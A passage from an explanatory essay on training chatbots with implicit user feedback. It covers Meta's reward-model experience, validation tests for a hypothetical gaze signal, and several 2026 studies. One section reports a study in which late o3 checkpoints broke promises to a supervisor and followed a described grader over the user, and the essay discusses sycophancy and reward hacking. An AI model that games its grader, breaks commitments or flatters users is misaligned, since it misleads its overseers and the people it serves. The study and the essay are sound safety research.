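| Rated some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, at different rates from others | Signs of the kind of chat, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Were already in a good or bad mood from earlier messages | The mood of the conversation so far |

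The predictions can still be accurate. If people often give a thumbs up when they say goodnight, a farewell predicts a thumbs up. But a chatbot trained to maximise the prediction could learn to wish people goodnight in the middle of a conversation. The third problem resembles the data leakage in EEG studies.

The twelfth version showed that the main reward could also fail. Meta trains separate reward models on user conversations and internal ones, and checks how often each scores a new version's answers higher than the old one's. For version 12, the reward model based on user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. For the one based on internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed.

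Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, but the reward doesn't always cause such an increase. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Preferences also change as the product does. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from the October batch only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The next model, trained on the October data, reached 64.4%. A reward model can therefore go out of date, as steering-based drowsiness detectors can, but here the training itself contributes to the change.

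### Learning what the grader rewards

A sycophantic model may just have learned a habit that earned high scores. Or training may teach a model to work out what its grader (the system or person scoring it) rewards, and to do that instead of what its developers want. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented news articles, textbooks and similar documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then does what its documents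 say the grader rewards, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then face a task it could finish only by using that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

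| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late version seems the more honest of the two, but its honesty depended far more than the other's on what it had learned about the grader. The same tendency appeared in a much simpler test. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

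A reward-seeking model may pass an honesty test but behave well only while it predicts that someone will score it. Teachers in Jinhua noticed a similar reactivity.

The experiment doesn't show that training on human approval has this effect. The o3 run focused on capabilities, and the invented documents described the kind of automated grader that checks whether code works. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. The documents themselves affected honesty too, since both sets made the early version break far fewer promises than before. Even so, across 14 coding tests the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience would not explain the results.

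### When approval improves a model

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that models will inevitably exploit flaws in their reward when complex human aims are reduced to a simple score and then optimised hard. Some exploitation probably is inevitable, but it doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. In the flattery example, users benefit whenever flattery takes little enough effort, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, early optimisation helped. On most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, stronger optimisation made answers more truthful.

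Meta's characters are the best commercial example. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, raising how many people engaged by up to 8.8% and how much they engaged by up to 19.4%. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Both improvements had causes besides approval. Annotators also marked broken instructions and rewrote the answers, which teaches a model much more directly than a preference does, and some of the rise in engagement came from a new ability to generate images.

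After version 12, Meta also limited how hard it optimised. It now aims for a reward-model win rate of 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. It uses predictions of thumbs ratings and of whether users will continue the conversation only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers to select training examples. This still rewards farewells a little, but the chatbot can't keep finding new ways to raise the predictions.

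The 65% limit is a rule of thumb from one product. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a more general account of how far a developer can go. They model training as a choice among answers of unknown quality, guided by *M* comparisons and limited to a KL divergence of *K*. The largest possible gain then grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

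Allowing more drift stops helping once *K* exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and beyond that point the developer risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the maximum gain, but very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the maximum by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

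Those experiments used a large reward model in place of people, as did the study by Gao and colleagues. The formula therefore describes how much approval a developer can gain, and users benefit only to the extent that approval reflects what is good for them.

The same question applies to Meta's results, because engagement was both the company's goal and its test. People may chat for longer because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two. Version 7 also scored lower than Meta's general-purpose model of the same size on a test of difficult maths problems, with 50.5% against 68.0%. That would matter to a pupil who asked a fictional character for help with homework, though it hardly matters to someone who is just chatting with one.

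## How can a reaction signal be tested before a model is trained on it?

Before training on a new reaction signal, a developer can work out what else should be true if the signal is valid, then check.

Take an invented proposal. A company wants to reward its chatbot for interesting answers, and plans to detect interest with a webcam that measures how long people look at each answer. A webcam can score an answer only after someone has read it, so the company would train a reward model to predict looking time from the text. Before doing so, it could run six tests:

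| Test | What the company does | Result that counts against gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Writes down what "interest" means and what it should lead to | Nobody can name a finding that would end the project |
| Transfer | Tries new people and new tasks | Looking time predicts interest no better than answer length does |
| Separation | Compares interesting answers with confusing, surprising and alarming ones | People look just as long at the confusing ones |
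| Groups | Measures errors separately for different kinds of reader | The software is often wrong about slow readers |
| Experiment | Makes people more interested in the same text | Looking time stays the same |
| Small-scale optimisation | Selects answers with long predicted looking times | Looking time rises, but people get less out of the answers |

### What would prove the signal wrong?

Interest might mean enjoying an answer, finding it relevant or wanting to know more. The company has to pick one, because an answer about a tax deadline can be highly relevant without being enjoyable. If it picks "wanting to know more", it can ask readers about that. Interest presumably matters because of what it leads to, so the company should also name a later outcome, such as whether people can use the information the next day.

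The company should decide in advance which results would make it give up on gaze as a signal. One sensible rule is to drop gaze unless it predicts stated interest clearly better than answer length does, since long answers take longer to read whether or not they interest the reader. Without such a rule, the company could explain away any disappointing result, as the supplier of Britain's benefit lie detector did when it blamed improper use.

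The readers' ratings need checking too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In one dataset, a person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, so it may not be typical.

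Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, because someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Unreliable ratings also limit how good the gaze signal can look:

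highest expected correlation = √(reliability of ratings × reliability of looking time)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation would be only about 0.55 even if looking time tracked interest perfectly apart from random error. A company that didn't know this might reject a good signal because the labels were unreliable.

### Asking again when the result is known

The timing of a rating also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that judgements made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with two versions of a shopping chatbot. A language model played the customer and supplied the training feedback. It gave feedback on one version straight after the conversation, and on the other only after learning whether the purchase had met the customer's needs.

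The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
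| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

Participants in this study had requirements assigned by the researchers and learned the result within the same session, so their second ratings may differ from those of customers who have lived with a television for a month.

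Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes, so training on hindsight doesn't require waiting for real ones. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

The gaze company could ask readers right after they read an answer how interesting it was, and ask the next day whether it was worth reading. If looking time predicts only the first rating, it may measure catchy writing better than it measures useful content.

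### New readers and confused readers

The company should test the signal on people whose data it didn't use for training, to avoid the leakage that inflated many EEG results. It should also test the signal on new tasks. A link between looking time and interest that holds for film trivia could disappear when people follow a recipe, because they keep looking away to cook, or when they check a contract, because they may read every line even if it bores them.

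A signal can pass these tests and still make a bad reward. Suppose 30% of answers interest their readers, 20% confuse them and 50% do neither. Readers linger over 60% of the interesting answers, 70% of the confusing ones and 20% of the rest. If someone lingers, the probability that the answer interested them rises from 30% to 43%, so lingering is evidence of interest. But if lingering is rewarded, confusing answers earn the reward more often than interesting ones, so training could teach the chatbot to confuse people.

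To check for this, the company could write four equally long versions of the same answer: one that is clear and engaging, one with the steps in a muddled order, one with a surprising but useless fact, and one with a needlessly alarming warning. Each reader would see one version and then describe their reaction. If looking time can't distinguish the engaging version from the others, collecting more of the same data won't help. Another measure might, such as how often people reread a sentence, but it would need the same test.

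### Whom does the software misread?

People reading in a second language may look longer at every answer. The software would then overestimate their interest and reward the chatbot for answers that bored them. A small test may include too few people from an affected group to measure such errors precisely. If 5% of users have dyslexia, a random sample of 200 people will include about 10 of them. If the software misread 3 of those 10, the measured error rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Testing 100 people with dyslexia would reduce that margin to about 9 points at the same error rate, so the company would need to deliberately recruit more of them.

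The labels may also mean different things to different groups. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because both people can answer consistently. The company could ask some readers what they took "interesting" to mean, or check whether groups that agree on most questions differ sharply on one.

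### When users don't react

Some users will leave the webcam off, which doesn't mean the answer bored them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tackle a similar problem with actions such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two things, each of which is either 0 or 1:

copied = approved × acted

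A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of casual chat replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, 5% of the chat replies they like, and none that they dislike. They would then copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all chat replies, so a reward model that counted every uncopied answer as a failure would score factual answers far above chat replies, even though users like both equally often.

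ImplicitRM estimates the chance that a user approves and the chance that they act. It uses these to calculate the probability that a user approved of an answer they didn't copy, trains on the result and repeats the process. In this example, the correct probabilities would be 67% for an uncopied factual answer and 79% for an uncopied chat reply.

On three datasets, ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when uncopied answers counted as failures. The best rival methods reached 28%, 48% and 75%, so ImplicitRM's advantage over them was fairly small. The tests used explicit ratings with some labels hidden to simulate copying, so it is unclear how well the method works on real users' behaviour.

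Copying data show only the chance that a user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user copies. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those copy, or that 5% are satisfied and 80% of those copy. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but copying data alone can't guarantee that they are. To check, a company could ask a random sample of users who didn't copy whether they were satisfied.

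ImplicitRM also assumes that copying always means approval. For gaze, the equivalent assumption is that a long look always means interest, so the method would make sense only if the signal had already passed the test for confusion.

### Changing the interest instead of the text

A stronger test changes people's interest while keeping the text the same. The company could give everyone the same explanation of travel insurance but tell a random half that they will choose a policy for a real trip afterwards. If this group reports more interest, it should also look longer. The company could then use a less readable font without giving anyone more reason to care. If the font affects looking time more than the trip does, the webcam is mostly measuring how hard the text is to read.

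Experiments can also be necessary when users misjudge what helps them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and gradually favours those that seem to work. An observer sees the choices but not the results. If the user misperceives results in a fixed way, the apparent success rate of an option is:

apparent rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

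Here *u* is the share of successes that the user recognises, and *v* is the share of failures that they mistake for successes. Suppose plain answers solve 60% of a user's problems and flattering answers solve 40%, but the user mistakes half of the flattering failures for successes. Flattering answers then seem to work 70% of the time, so the user comes to prefer them.

An observer couldn't distinguish this user's choices from those of an unbiased user whom flattery really did help 70% of the time, however many choices they recorded. (The published proof applies the same distortion to every option, but the argument also works when the distortion differs between options.)

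Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident users are in an option, the more of its failures they ignore. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can detect this by making a favoured option fail several times in a row, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have abandoned it. In simulations, biased and unbiased users became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 when users chose freely. It is not yet known whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. Forced failures can be useless for detecting a fixed bias.

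No company should try this on its customers, because sixteen failures in a row would drive people away, and the researchers say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. But in a separate simulation of users with a fixed bias, an observer who could see the real results identified the biased users without interfering. The gaze company would therefore benefit more from finding out whether answers solved people's problems than from recording another million looks.

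### Optimising a little, then checking

A signal's performance on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its performance on the unusual ones that training may produce. The company should generate batches of 4, 16 and 64 answers to each question in a set, pick the answer with the longest predicted looking time from each batch, and show it to new readers. If actual looking time rises with batch size while next-day usefulness falls, the signal isn't safe to train on. It might still be good enough for ranking answers, which is how Meta uses its predictions of thumbs ratings.

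Testing a reward model by having it choose among finished answers is quick, but it only imperfectly predicts how well the model will work in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Its scores showed strong criterion validity, correlating at 0.87 across 113 reward models with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers on other tests.

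The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less accurately. Malik and colleagues tried it with 17 reward models, and all the reasonably good ones produced similar results, except that some top scorers did badly when they were built on a different base model from the chatbot. The researchers conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the new benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, and the correlations for two alternatives were 0.03 and 0.14. One possible reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmark answers can differ substantially from those the chatbot writes during training.

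Some errors also matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that generous scores for mediocre answers can delay a model's progress towards better ones, so scoring mediocre answers too low can help. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to account for such effects, but the adjusted measure's correlation with improvement after training stayed below 0.4 for four small language models and was sometimes negative. The experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement, but they are still a good reason to do a trial run instead of relying on accuracy.

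Shang and colleagues also prove that errors about very rare answers have little effect when training is limited. Stronger optimisation, though, can make rare answers common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford a few expert labels to correct a cheap judge before training on it. If the experts label only ordinary answers, they may never see the rare ones that the judge badly overrates.

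Envelope sampling is their solution. The developer first optimises a trial model against the uncorrected judge, then asks experts to label some of its answers, favouring the less common ones. The proof behind the method limits how much worse the final model can be than one trained on the experts' own judgements:

loss ≤ (β ÷ 2) × coverage × remaining error

Here β is the strength of optimisation, and the remaining error is how much the corrected judge still disagrees with the experts on the kinds of answer they labelled. Coverage depends on the answer that is most underrepresented in the experts' sample compared with the trained model's answers. If an answer makes up 1 in 1,000 of the answers the experts see but half of the answers the trained model gives, coverage is at least 500. Envelope sampling chooses the sample that keeps coverage as low as possible in the worst case.

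The researchers compared the method with labelling ordinary answers in two experiments:

| | Before training | Labels on ordinary answers | Labels from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | 3.1% | Above 33% | 2.1% |

In the clinical experiment, the judge rewarded complete notes, so a model could raise its score by inventing a pulse or blood pressure reading. Each method used eight labelled notes. In the trivia experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with it. Each method used 256 labels.

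These are large differences, but GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the clinical notes in place of physicians, and the trivia experiment allowed only two answers to each question. Dandapanthula and colleagues also assume that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which a developer usually can't verify. Envelope sampling might therefore help with a gaze signal that was right about most answers and overrated a few strange ones, but there is less reason to expect it to help with a signal that measured confusion all along.

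### Are the tests worth the trouble?

Some of these tests cost little, which matters because the appeal of implicit feedback is that it is cheap. Repeating a few questions shows whether ratings are stable, and picking the best of 16 answers requires no further training of the chatbot. If the company finds early on that people look longest at confusing answers, it can stop before paying for anything else. A full set of tests would still take weeks, and developers may object that this is slow and expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows the minimum amount of checking that would meaningfully improve the data.

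Delayed outcomes are also noisy because what people achieve the next day depends on much more than one answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in task success from 70% to 65%, the company would need about 1,400 people in each group. That is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a company with millions of users.

Noisy outcomes can still be worth collecting. In the shopping study, where about 100 people used each chatbot, ratings of the worse one varied more after people learned the result, but only these later ratings revealed the problem. Missing replies are harder to deal with, because if people who received bad advice ignore the follow-up survey, the chatbot will look better than it is.

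The most fundamental objection is that every outcome measure is a proxy too. A next-day quiz may test memory more than understanding, and even the measure of benefit in the shopping study was a formula the researchers chose. But an imperfect outcome measure can still expose a bad signal, as long as its errors have different causes from the signal's. Muddled writing may make people look longer, but it is unlikely to also improve their quiz scores and help them finish a task sooner. For the same reason, Campbell and Fiske recommended combining very different methods. The company also has to keep at least one of these outcomes out of training, because any outcome it rewards becomes another target.
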